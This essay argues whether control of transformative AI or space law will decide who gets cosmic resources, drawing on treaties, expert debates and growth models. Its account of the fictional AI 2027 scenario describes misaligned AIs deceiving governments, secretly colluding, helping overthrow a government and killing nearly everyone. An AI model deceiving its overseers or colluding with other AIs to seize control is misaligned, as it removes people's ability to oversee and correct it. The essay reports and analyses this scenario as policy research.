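# Whether control of transformative AI, rather than space law, will decide who gets cosmic resources

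## What the dispute is about

Cosmic resources are the energy and matter beyond Earth, from ice on the Moon and metals in asteroids to the light of the Sun and other stars. Space rules are the treaties, national laws, licences and shared norms on who may use, own or exclude others from parts of space. So far there has been little to divide, because nobody can reach more than a tiny fraction of these resources. Advanced AI could extend that reach. Some doubt that the rules would then matter, because a country or company with far more capable AI than everyone else might simply take what it wants. Others think the rules would still affect who gets what, even among actors with very powerful AI.

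Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the dispute depends on how many actors would hold it. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage has a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. It could use that lead to set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that no rival can challenge. But a leader might hold back or lose its lead before acting on it, and a singleton could also arise without such a lead if states peacefully agreed to form a world government. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold powerful AI and none can dominate the rest.

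### Why AI brings the question closer

Cheaper rockets have already made the question of who owns space slightly more practical. According to *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, launching a kilogram cost roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle and costs under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. SpaceX is aiming for about $10. 80,000 Hours still considers truly self-sustaining settlements a long way off.

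AI could shorten the wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its argument on growth rates. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI's growth barely affects the combined total while its share is small, but once AI does about as much thinking as all humans together, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress would then probably take less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would advance much faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, which presumably include much of space engineering.

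Reaching space takes physical production as well as ideas, and the paper also expects an industrial explosion, in which production grows very fast once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Such growth would create demand for energy and material from beyond Earth, and the paper lists races to grab them among the challenges that people should prepare for now. 80,000 Hours describes a more extreme scenario, which it calls very speculative, in which small, very fast probes build settlements and more probes wherever they arrive. A short burst of launches might then settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and people on Earth would find the result hard to reverse. But if even the milder scenario is roughly right, who owns what in space will become a practical question within decades.

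### The rules now in force

The basic text of space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. It had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). Malaysia ratified it in October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the treaty.

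Article I of the Outer Space Treaty allows all states to explore and use outer space freely and equally, with free access to every area of celestial bodies, but requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Article II prohibits national appropriation of space or any celestial body by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for what its private firms do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them, so being private gives a firm no obvious way around the treaty.

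Other clauses of the Outer Space Treaty also bear on the dispute. Under Article VIII, whoever builds a station on the Moon owns it, but Article II bars any nation from claiming the ground beneath it. Article XII opens such stations to visits from other parties on a reciprocal basis, with reasonable notice. A state must consult before starting a project that it has reason to think could interfere harmfully with another state's. But the treaty sets up no court or penalties, and any party can withdraw with one year's notice.

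The Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, was a later attempt to go further, and it mostly failed. 80,000 Hours describes its rules on natural resources as fairly demanding. The UN's status list for the agreement showed 17 parties in January 2025, and the biggest space powers, the United States, Russia and China, were not among them. France and India signed in the early 1980s but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and left in January 2024.

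Some governments have legislated on their own instead. The US Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 explicitly gives American citizens and companies private property rights in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed space resource laws. These laws give a company title to what it extracts, without making any national claim to part of the Moon, and formally leave the ban on national appropriation intact.

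The United States has also gathered support through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that it and seven other countries signed in October 2020. The number of signatories rose from 61 in late January 2026 (Payload, *The Artemis Accords by the Numbers*) to 77 by 19 October, when Uzbekistan signed (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The ten principles cover, among other things, space resources and ways for operators to avoid interfering with each other. Some observers see the Accords' safety zones, which are perimeters around a country's landing sites, as a first step towards claiming territory. According to the news report *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), the Accords apply only to governments' civil activities, so they do not cover companies or military programmes. China and Russia have a joint lunar programme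 with a rival framework.

### What the rules leave open

The Outer Space Treaty does not settle whether a company may dig ice out of a lunar crater and sell it. Article I gives everyone the freedom to use the Moon, but Article II forbids appropriation by means of use. On one reading, the company may own the ice as long as nobody claims the crater, much as a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. On another, taking the ice is appropriation because nobody can replace it.

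The difference is small for a few tonnes of ice but enormous for the projects that transformative AI might make possible. A firm that dismantles a whole asteroid claims no territory but leaves nothing for anyone else. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, raises the same difficulty because its owner could use nearly all the Sun's light without claiming the Sun itself.

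UN negotiators are working on a smaller version of this problem in a COPUOS group, the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities, which has been refining a set of non-binding principles on space resources. The group's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (October 2025) separated concepts on which members broadly agreed from text that only individual members had proposed. One proposed sentence would have settled the case of the ice by stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission from an observer body, listed this sentence among the points without a common understanding.

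The chair told delegates in April 2026 that the group would hold up to six more meetings and aim for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A consolidated draft followed in September. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, explains that the chair had by then selected, combined or removed the earlier alternatives, though member states can still revise the text. A binding treaty looks unlikely to come next. Elsewhere in the UN transcript, a delegation, apparently the American one, calls the present legal framework effective and sees no need for further binding agreements. The group works to a five-year plan, and if technology advanced by a century in a decade, about fifty years' worth of change would happen during that plan.

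Space law has even fewer rules for other stars. Article II sets no outer limit on the space it covers, so its wording also bars states from claiming other stars. But the treaty has no procedure for sharing out a star and no rule on what early arrivals owe to those who come later. 80,000 Hours treats sovereignty beyond the solar system as an open question. It suggests that agreement there might be easier to reach than on asteroid mining, because governments give little weight to such distant gains and so can be generous about them, but it concedes that this may not hold in practice.

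### Three claims in one slogan

People sometimes summarise the sceptical case as "space governance is downstream of AI". This can mean at least three things, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

In its mildest version, the claim that control of AI will decide who gets cosmic resources is about where the rules for space come from. On this view, the states and companies with the best AI will have the most say over the rules because they have the most to offer and to threaten. A person can believe this and still think the rules matter a great deal.

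The dependence thesis is stronger. It is the claim that once the distribution of power over advanced AI is fixed, space rules make no further difference to who gets cosmic resources. In the notation of conditional probability:

P(division | AI power, rules) = P(division | AI power)

Here "division" means who gets which share, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the forecast of someone who knows both how control over advanced AI is distributed and which space rules are in force. The right side is the forecast of someone who knows only how that control is distributed. If the two forecasts always agree, knowing the space rules doesn't improve the forecast.

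AI power can shape the rules even if the dependence thesis is false, as an invented example shows. State A has a long lead in AI over state B, and the two are negotiating over the Moon's best ice deposits. They will adopt either a cap, under which neither may take more than 60% of the sites, or a rule of first come, first served. The chance of a cap would have been 90% without A's lead but is 30% with it, so AI power has affected the rules. Suppose that, with the same lead in both cases, A has a 90% chance of taking more than 60% of the sites under first come, first served, but only a 20% chance under the cap, because it sometimes cheats but usually finds the agreement worth keeping. Someone who knows only about A's lead should put the chance that A takes more than 60% at 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. Someone who also knows the rule should put it at 0.2 or 0.9. These forecasts differ, so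 the equation fails. It would hold if A were equally likely to take more than 60% under either rule. People disagree about whether a real state in A's position would ever respect the cap, and this example doesn't settle that.

In the equation, "AI power" has to mean capability, such as who runs which systems and on how many chips. If it also included what those actors want and which promises they intend to keep, the thesis would be nearly true by definition. The equation could also hold even if the rules influenced the division. If A's lead completely determined the text of the rules, nobody could learn anything from the text that they couldn't already infer from the lead, and the equation would hold even if A obeyed every word. A better test is to ask whether the division would change if someone changed the rules while AI power stayed the same. This test deliberately leaves out any effect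 that runs through AI itself, as when rules on orbits help one company put data centres in space and so gain its lead.

The slogan can also be read as advice that effort is better spent on AI. Forum exchanges on the subject, and the probabilities people offer in them, tend to mix this advice with the dependence thesis, but the advice also depends on how much effort the work takes and how likely it is to succeed. Space rules might matter, yet working on them could still be a poor use of a career if hardly anyone can change them. 80,000 Hours leans toward this view. It recommends work on space governance only sometimes, because it knows of fewer openings there than in its top-priority problems. However, it also counts fewer than five people researching the subject with the very long run in view, so an extra person could be unusually useful. Even someone who fully accepts the dependence thesis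 could value arms control in orbit, since it may lower the risk of a war between great powers on Earth well before anyone divides up resources in space.

The dispute is over the dependence thesis. Its defenders expect the division of cosmic resources to follow power over AI, whatever the space rules are. Its opponents hold the independent-lever view, that space rules change the division even if the distribution of AI power stays the same. They can still agree that AI power shapes those rules, or that AI is the better area to work on.

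## Scenario arguments and expert estimates

No actor with transformative AI has yet taken control of resources in space, so much of the argument over the dependence thesis relies on imagined futures. People describe a way that AI could develop, ask what effect space rules would have in that future, and guess how likely it is. Few have done this at length. Several of them work on space governance themselves, and they concede a surprising amount to the sceptics.

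### Five futures

Fin Moorhouse wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to space governance, and in 2022 he opened it to public discussion as the *Space governance problem profile*. One critic objected that it left AI until last, when AI would probably settle whether anything else in it mattered. In this debate a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. It is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended, and misaligned if it pursues others. The critic sketched five futures:

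- A misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity or permanently confines it. Space rules achieve nothing.
- An aligned superintelligence becomes a singleton. It soon surpasses everything that people had worked out about space, so their earlier efforts are wasted.
- Several actors, such as national governments, each have a very capable AI that shares some of their values. The AIs fail to find or commit to deals that would benefit everyone, and this holds back expansion into space. Norms from before could soften the failure, perhaps only slightly.
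- People decide that superintelligence is too dangerous to build for a few centuries, and they manage to stop anyone from building it. A head start in space might then be worth a very small amount.
- Superintelligence proves much harder than expected and takes many more decades, or centuries. In the meantime, rivalry in space could sour relations between states and make it harder for them to cooperate on other dangers, including AI.

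The critic accepted that rules could matter in a world with several AIs, under an AI ban, or during a long delay in AI development, but thought all three unlikely. In the critic's view, a superintelligence would probably become a singleton, which would make decades of work on space treaties useless.

The ban and the delay have little bearing on the dependence thesis, which concerns a world that already has very powerful AI. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, human rules have no effect. The critic's case therefore requires both that rules be useless under an aligned singleton and that a singleton be much more likely than a world of several rival AIs.

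The claim about the aligned singleton is weaker than it looks, because it rests on the critic's argument that a superintelligence would do our thinking for us, and do it better. That is a good reason to expect research to become obsolete, since a superintelligence might take an afternoon to improve on ten years of work on the best way to allocate asteroids. But a treaty also records what the parties promised each other, and better thinking doesn't cancel those promises. An AI that has worked out the most efficient use of Jupiter still needs some view on whose interests count, and the government that built it could tell it to honour existing commitments or to ignore them. The critic later granted something close to this, saying that questions with answers, whether in engineering or in ethics, could wait for the AI, but that getting powerful people to care about others might need preparation.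 Who gets what in space depends at least as much on whether powerful people care about others as on answering those questions.

The critic also argued from timing. Suppose a self-sustaining settlement on Mars would take 80 years without superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives after 60. It could then redo those 60 years of progress in about five, or destroy everything built so far. Health work doesn't have this problem, because people saved today get to enjoy the years in between. This is a fair point about settlements and about rules written decades too early, but it doesn't apply to rules written shortly before superintelligence arrives, or with its help.

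### How much early work would survive

Moorhouse agreed with most of this. He accepted that space will matter greatly this century only if transformative AI arrives, and he saw little value in speeding up space technology. He thought that probably not much early research and precedent-setting would survive the arrival of transformative AI, even with alignment solved. But if people had firmly concluded beforehand that nobody should rush to settle space as soon as AI made it possible, he thought there was some chance that the conclusion would still make a difference. He excluded arms control in orbit from this assessment, as it can bring benefits much sooner.

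Carson Ezell, another space governance researcher, similarly conceded that specific regulations from before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across practically all intellectual work) would quite likely not be very important. But Ezell expected the values of the leading space actors to matter a great deal and some of the framework to last, so Ezell favoured working on mechanisms that could scale up to help those actors coordinate later.

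These statements carry some weight because they come from people who chose this field and had every reason to claim more for it. But both were talking about whether *early* rules would last, while the dependence thesis is about whether any rules make a difference once AI power is fixed. Even if every treaty now in force had lost all force by 2050, the thesis could still be false if the treaties that replaced them shaped how cosmic resources were divided.

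Moorhouse and another participant also replied that the objection proves too much. If transformative AI makes all early work on space rules pointless, it should also make trying to improve political institutions or people's values pointless. Few people believe that, so most people should doubt the objection too.

This objection applies to less work than intended. Better institutions do some good before transformative AI arrives, so they are worth having even if AI later replaces them. Rules on AI companies can change who controls the AI. The objection holds only against work whose benefits all come after transformative AI and which has no influence on how that AI turns out. That category is narrow, but it includes rules for dividing up the Sun's light.

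The reply is stronger against anyone who is *certain* that nothing will survive. Most sceptics about space rules seem to expect ownership of chip factories and AI companies to still matter in a world of very powerful AI; otherwise it would be odd to care so much about who owns them now. They need to explain why a title to a factory in Taiwan would still count when a title to a crater on the Moon would not. One reasonable answer is that courts and police enforce the title to the factory, but that makes the dispute about enforcement, and states can build enforcement where there was none.

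### Power without unified government

In December 2025, Jordan Stone, a researcher on space governance, had a similar argument with a critic who saw no reason to work on the subject before AGI. The critic reasoned that either alignment fails and everything goes badly, or it succeeds and AGI sorts out space governance along with everything else.

Stone answered that much of the probability lies between these extremes. Several companies or countries could hold AGIs with competing goals, an AGI could be perfectly loyal only to its owner, or robotics could advance very fast without AGI. In each case, the technical power to industrialise space might arrive without a wise or unified government to direct it. Leaders could also ignore good advice, and laws or public opinion could keep AI out of government. An AI might also be very good at automated construction but poor at diplomacy.

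Stone named several things that would then persist. Whoever already had launch capacity, fuel depots or sites at the lunar poles would keep an advantage. Governments would inherit whatever coordinating bodies existed at the time. Early military systems in space, such as distant sensors and autonomous interceptors, would become hard to remove. AGI could not undo all this at once, because it could not instantly get the world's governments to agree.

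The critic thought this proved the opposite. If early arrangements become permanent when AGI arrives, so will dictatorships, military power, class differences and the market position of every large firm. Nobody can fix all of that in the decade or so before AGI, and space isn't special. The critic thought the sensible response would be to work on AGI itself, so that it doesn't make these arrangements permanent.

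This is quite strong as advice about where to put effort, but it fails as an argument for the dependence thesis. If early arrangements persist everywhere, early space rules persist too, which is roughly what the independent-lever view predicts. Space also differs from most of the critic's examples because almost nothing there has an owner yet, so the rules in force when large-scale use begins would help to shape the first division of resources. Nearly everything of value on Earth is already owned, and freezing the arrangements would preserve an existing division.

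Stone's side also has a problem, because much of what Stone expects to persist is possession rather than rules. A company with the only fuel depot near the Moon has an advantage whether or not any treaty recognises it. Rules matter here mainly if licences or limits on how much one operator could hold influenced who got to build the depot. That would count against the dependence thesis, since owning a depot is different from controlling AI. But it requires a substantial space industry before transformative AI, and Stone accepts that the case for early work is stronger if AI takes off closer to 2060 than to 2030. The critic doubted that the industry would come first. Even at a hoped-for launch price of $200 per kilogram, putting an ordinary solar panel into orbit would cost about $4,000, or 10 to 30 times what a rooftop panel sells for. A panel built for space would weigh far less, so this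 overstates the problem, but the general point about cost stands. If transformative AI is less than a decade away, few depots will exist when it arrives.

The two also disagreed about whether an AI could be vastly superhuman at engineering and still clumsy at law and diplomacy, which the critic found hard to imagine. Stone's argument doesn't require such an AI. Even if every AGI were a brilliant diplomat, one working for Washington and another for Beijing would each serve its own side, and there would still be two sides. The outcome depends on whether anyone can give orders to everybody, and a more skilful adviser doesn't settle that.

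### What can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more careful case for acting early. They accept that people should leave some problems to later AI. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, spending more today on searching for drugs by hand has limited value. They think space is different, because some chances to govern it well will pass before superintelligence can help.

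MacAskill and Moorhouse start with a scenario in which one country or company wins without a fight. A leader with a temporary technological edge grabs resources in the solar system first, and growth from those resources turns the edge into lasting dominance. Because the leader need not attack anyone, or even make anyone poorer in absolute terms, other countries would have no obvious moment at which to resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if an exclusive grab clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

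In this account, a violation of the law gives countries that already have the power to intervene a shared point at which to do so. The law can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's strength, but only if others can see the violation as it happens and are still able to stop the leader at that time. By definition, they could not stop a leader with a decisive strategic advantage. The argument therefore applies only to the period before anyone has such an advantage, and it gets weaker the shorter that period is.

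They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes toward other stars at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. They also suspect that a star system is easier to defend than to attack, so the first arrivals could keep what they took indefinitely. They suggest an agreement that nobody send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, or at least not without wide approval. The agreement would not have to settle who gets which star. It would give people time to use superintelligence to think about that question before anyone claimed the stars.

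*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons why waiting could be harmful. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence may not speed that up much while humans still have to agree to them. Precedents can also persist, as the most recent major agreement on space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. The most interesting reason is that before anyone has superintelligence, no country can be sure of winning, so even the favourite has a reason to insure itself against losing.

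In a hypothetical example, country A has an 80% chance of getting superintelligence first, and country B has a 20% chance. Without a deal, the winner takes everything in space. With a deal, A gets 80% and B gets 20% regardless of who wins. Suppose each country values a share by its square root, so that each additional amount adds less value than the one before. The deal is then worth √0.8, or about 0.89, to A, compared with 0.80 for the gamble. For B, it is worth about 0.45, compared with 0.20. Both countries therefore expect to do better by signing. But if A wins, it would gain by breaking the deal, because taking everything is worth 1.00 to it and keeping the deal is still worth only 0.89.

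So a binding deal would move a fifth of all the resources from A to B without changing A's power over AI, as the independent-lever view allows. If nothing binds A after it wins, the deal moves nothing. A country that values shares in proportion to their size also has no incentive to sign, because the gamble and the deal are equally good for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognize that making the deal binding is the hard part, and suggest that AI could help, for instance if two countries verifiably built their automated militaries to obey the treaty.

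MacAskill and Moorhouse's concrete proposals are more modest than their argument. States could ban the ownership of space resources, require UN approval for using them, or just promote a norm against grabbing them. The limits could be temporary, or could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a trigger is attractive because it requires no sacrifice from anyone today. They share the hope, expressed in the 80,000 Hours guide, that low interest in missions beyond the solar system will make agreement about them easier.

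They wrote in 2025 that major new agreements on space were likely by around 2027, relying mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. The timing has not worked out quite as they expected. The UN working group hopes to finish a set of principles by 2027, but these will not be binding, so any precedent they set would be much weaker than the Outer Space Treaty.

Moorhouse has since put less weight on treaties. In April 2026 he answered questions from the public during a discussion week announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026). One questioner put to him a close version of the dependence thesis, that global treaties won't matter if any great power gains a decisive advantage. Moorhouse agreed that people should not expect binding international treaties to hold, and said that the main case for working on space does not rest on them. He pointed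 instead to the chance that space will affect AI development, for example through data centres in orbit, and to the fact that most physical resources are in space and might come within reach in decades. He added that some policy levers do not depend on international treaties, but he did not name them.

That is a large concession from someone who had argued a year earlier that robust international agreements could make a race for resources more cooperative. The two positions are compatible, since an agreement that would help if it held may still be unlikely to hold. But it means that most of the influence would have to come from the unnamed levers. National policy is the obvious candidate. A commenter who works in the satellite industry had already argued, in the discussion of the *Space governance problem profile*, that American policy was probably easier to act on than broad international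 agreements. The American government can enforce its licences, so a licence could well decide which of several American companies gets a site. It would do much less to restrain the government itself, which can rewrite the licence.

### Two endings of *AI 2027*

Most scenarios in this debate are a sentence or two long. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters including Eli Lifland published in 2025, is a detailed story with dates, and it follows events into space. It centers on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits in late 2027, when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down after finding signs that its AI is misaligned.

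In the ending where the race continues, both countries hand their armies and economies to misaligned AIs. To avoid fighting each other, the two AIs persuade their governments to replace them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The humans celebrate this as a peace deal, but Consensus-1 serves the goals of the AIs that made it. Human space law has no influence on the outcome: Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030, and by 2035 its robots have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun.

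In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned with a small committee of executives and officials. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 and the United States are more powerful, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also help overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more. According to a note in the story, the two AIs reach the exact split by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than ordinary negotiation.

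Neither AI trusts the other, so they focus on enforcing the treaty. They design a new AI (also called Consensus-1 in this version) whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, and chips that can run only that AI. Both countries gradually replace their old chips with these. Once a large majority of chips on each side run the new AI, a country would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could break the treaty.

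The scenario gives sceptics of space law considerable support. The Outer Space Treaty has no role in either ending, and the shares follow power so closely that one AI can trade a country for a few percent of space. But the slowdown ending is full of rules. The AIs' secret agreement on property is itself a space rule, and a remarkably well-enforced one. If they had been just as strong but had never made it, they might have fought or raced, and the division would probably have been different. If they had written a 60–40 split into Consensus-1, that would have been the division. So the story supports the mild claim that the powerful write the rules. The balance of power would also have been enough to predict the division, even though the AIs' agreement is what sets it.

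The two AIs' bargain splits space between them, but the story doesn't settle which people get Safer-4's share. A note in *AI 2027* lists the allocation of property rights in space first among the decisions that society must make collectively or the government must enforce. By that point most countries have joined a world government with UN branding and obvious American control. The people who control the AI could keep everything. If they chose to share, they would need a principle for dividing it, and their own government long ago accepted the Outer Space Treaty's requirement that space benefit all countries. Space law might therefore have more influence on how the winners share resources than on who wins.

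A scenario like this can help test whether a sequence of events is coherent, and this one showed one way in which distrustful AIs might enforce a deal. It can't tell us how often events would go that way. The foreword to *AI 2027* now says that the writers' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so they did not all treat 2027 as the most likely date. In the slowdown ending, unlike the other, they tried to steer events to a good outcome, which they found harder. The deal between the AIs is therefore partly a prediction and partly a way to avoid a war in the plot.

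*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later variant of *AI 2027*, starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026. Two competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month, whereas OpenBrain dominates the American race in the original. More contenders make a world of several rival AIs more plausible, and even the 2022 critic thought norms might help in such a world. However, a month isn't necessarily a small gap in scenarios where AI research moves this fast. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only three months behind when China's leader begins to see that America could soon topple his government.

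### Putting numbers on the scenarios

Stone has also estimated how likely the contest is to reach space, describing three stages at which one actor could take control of the long-term future. The first is on Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins there, the contest moves to the solar system, where an actor could win by capturing the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins there either, it moves to other stars. Stone gives about a 70% chance that the long-term future is settled on Earth and about a 30% chance that it is settled in the solar system, leaving a negligible chance for other stars.

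It would be a mistake to read the 30% as the probability that space rules matter. It is a guess at how often, or how far, the outcome remains open after the contest on Earth. A first mover could still seize the Sun's energy in defiance of every rule. To get from Stone's estimate to the influence of rules, we need a second number for each scenario, which is how much the rules would change the division if that scenario came about. The overall influence is then a weighted sum:

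influence of rules = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × effect of rules in it)

Let "effect" mean the share of cosmic resources that would end up in different hands under different rules, with AI power the same. Suppose that rules have no effect if the contest ends on Earth and shift 10% of the resources if it continues into the solar system. Then

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

or 3% of all cosmic resources, on average. Only the 70% and 30% come from Stone. The effects are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. The table shows how the answer changes with both inputs, still with no effect in the scenarios that end on Earth.

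| Chance that the solar system decides | Rules shift 2% there | Rules shift 10% there | Rules shift 30% there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 15% |

The answers range from 0.2% to 15%, a factor of 75, though none of the inputs is absurd. Taken strictly, the dependence thesis requires the sum to be zero, so the effect must be zero in every scenario that has any chance of happening. Probably few of its defenders would insist on that. A more natural version is that the sum is too small to care about. That depends on what else the same effort could achieve, since even 0.2% of the resources beyond Earth would be vastly more than everything humanity has ever used.

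The zero is the least safe number in the calculation. It means that space governance has no effect if someone wins on Earth, whereas Stone thinks only that it matters less in that case. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the contest ends on Earth and an agreement still fixes the shares. If rules shifted 5% of the resources in such scenarios, they would add 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%, more than the solar system contributes in the original sum. For anyone who thinks a winner might honour earlier promises, the zero deserves more scrutiny than the 30%.

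The calculation also omits factors that could raise or lower its result. It treats the 70% and 30% as fixed, though a rule that stopped one company from taking the best asteroids might change how the contest in the solar system goes, or whether there is one. It also measures the influence of whatever rules are in force at the time, so someone deciding whether to work on space rules today would have to multiply by the chance that today's rules survive. If that chance were one in five, the 3% would fall to 0.6%. Moorhouse can therefore be right that most early work will have no lasting effect, and the dependence thesis can still be wrong.

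More estimates like Stone's would help, but they would help less if they came from the same circle. Moorhouse wrote the 2022 guide and co-wrote the 2025 paper, and he works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Stone thanks him for conversations about the ideas behind the three stages. In *jordanstone's quick takes*, Stone discusses a new space governance organisation that is growing out of a six-month research sprint organised by Forethought. *AI 2027* refers readers to a section of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper for more on dividing space. None of this is improper, but these people have read the same things and all expect very fast growth, so if one of them is wrong about it, the others probably are too.

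If the errors in *n* equally good estimates all have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them is about as informative as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.8, again only an illustration, that comes to about 1.2, so asking four more like-minded people adds about as much information as a fifth of one independent estimate.

Such a group is good at finding the steps in the argument and saying which ones it doubts, and it has been fairly candid about this. One reader told Stone that growth on Earth alone might bring a decisive strategic advantage before anyone needed to go to space, in which case the solar system should get much less than 30%. Stone replied that the question was open. Models of economic growth can at least partly address that question, unlike the 70/30 split itself.

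## Models of growth: whether an AI lead becomes a lead in space

A lead in AI is worth little in space until the leader turns it into rockets, factories and solar collectors. How many of these the leader could build depends on how production grows once machines do the work. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country might come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If he is right, the contest for cosmic resources could be over before anyone builds much in space.

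### How a lead could widen

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why growth might then keep accelerating. Doubling the stock of factories, robots and chips would by itself double output. The doubled population of AIs would probably also find some improvements, so output would more than double. The percentage growth rate would therefore rise as the economy got bigger, and a big economy would grow faster than a small one.

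History offers some support for this. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, although output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. He argues that more output used to lead to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, until richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that can do people's work would restore this loop. But the data are much better for the 150 years of steady growth, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

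A small example shows how the lead widens. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each grows according to

dY/dt = aY^1.5

where Y is output, t is time and a is a constant, the same for both. The percentage growth rate is then a√Y, so an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. Solving the equation shows that 1/√Y falls at the same steady pace in both economies, which means that the difference between their values of 1/√Y never changes. At the start it is

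1/√40 − 1/√60 = 0.1581 − 0.1291 = 0.0290

When the leader's output reaches 6,000, its 1/√Y is 0.0129. The follower's must be 0.0129 + 0.0290 = 0.0419, so its output is about 569. The leader has grown a hundredfold and the follower fourteenfold, which raises the leader's share from 60% to 91%.

The exponent of 1.5 is only an illustration, and Davidson's own charts use 2. The result is very sensitive to it:

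| Exponent of Y | Follower's output when the leader reaches 6,000 | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 4,000 | 60% |
| 1.1 | 3,180 | 65% |
| 1.25 | 1,876 | 76% |
| 1.5 | 569 | 91% |
| 2 | 118 | 98% |

Nobody has measured this exponent for an economy run by machines, and the most careful estimate of how fast such an economy could grow assumes that it is 1. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself with existing production methods. He found that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. This growth is no faster than exponential because Binder holds technology fixed. His more detailed account, *The AI industrial explosion*, treats the result as a conservative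 lower bound for anyone who also expects technology to improve.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt the higher exponents. Any exponent above 1, if it lasted, would take output to infinity in a finite time. According to an abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, Ord finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord was writing about AI research, but the point seems stronger for industry, where each cycle includes physical construction. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so the first and last rows of the table aren't the only possibilities.

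With exponential growth, a lead comes from starting early. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Between two otherwise equal countries, that is a split of 80% to 20%, which stays constant as both grow. A rival with 20% of the world's industry is weak but probably still has something to bargain with, while a rival with 2% may not.

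### Trade, copying and natural limits

Davidson's argument also requires the leader to start with more than half of world output and to keep the benefits of its growth at home. If the economies of 60 and 40 traded freely enough to act as one economy, both would grow at the rate set by their combined output of 100, and the leader's share would stay at 60%. A leader that starts below half would lose share if the others traded freely among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew alone while the rest of the world formed a bloc, then by the equation above its share would fall to 1.4% by the time the bloc had grown a hundredfold.

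Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would hurt, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but even if everyone's output fell by two thirds, their shares would stay the same. If output were doubling every year or faster, a government might accept such a loss because it could recover quickly.

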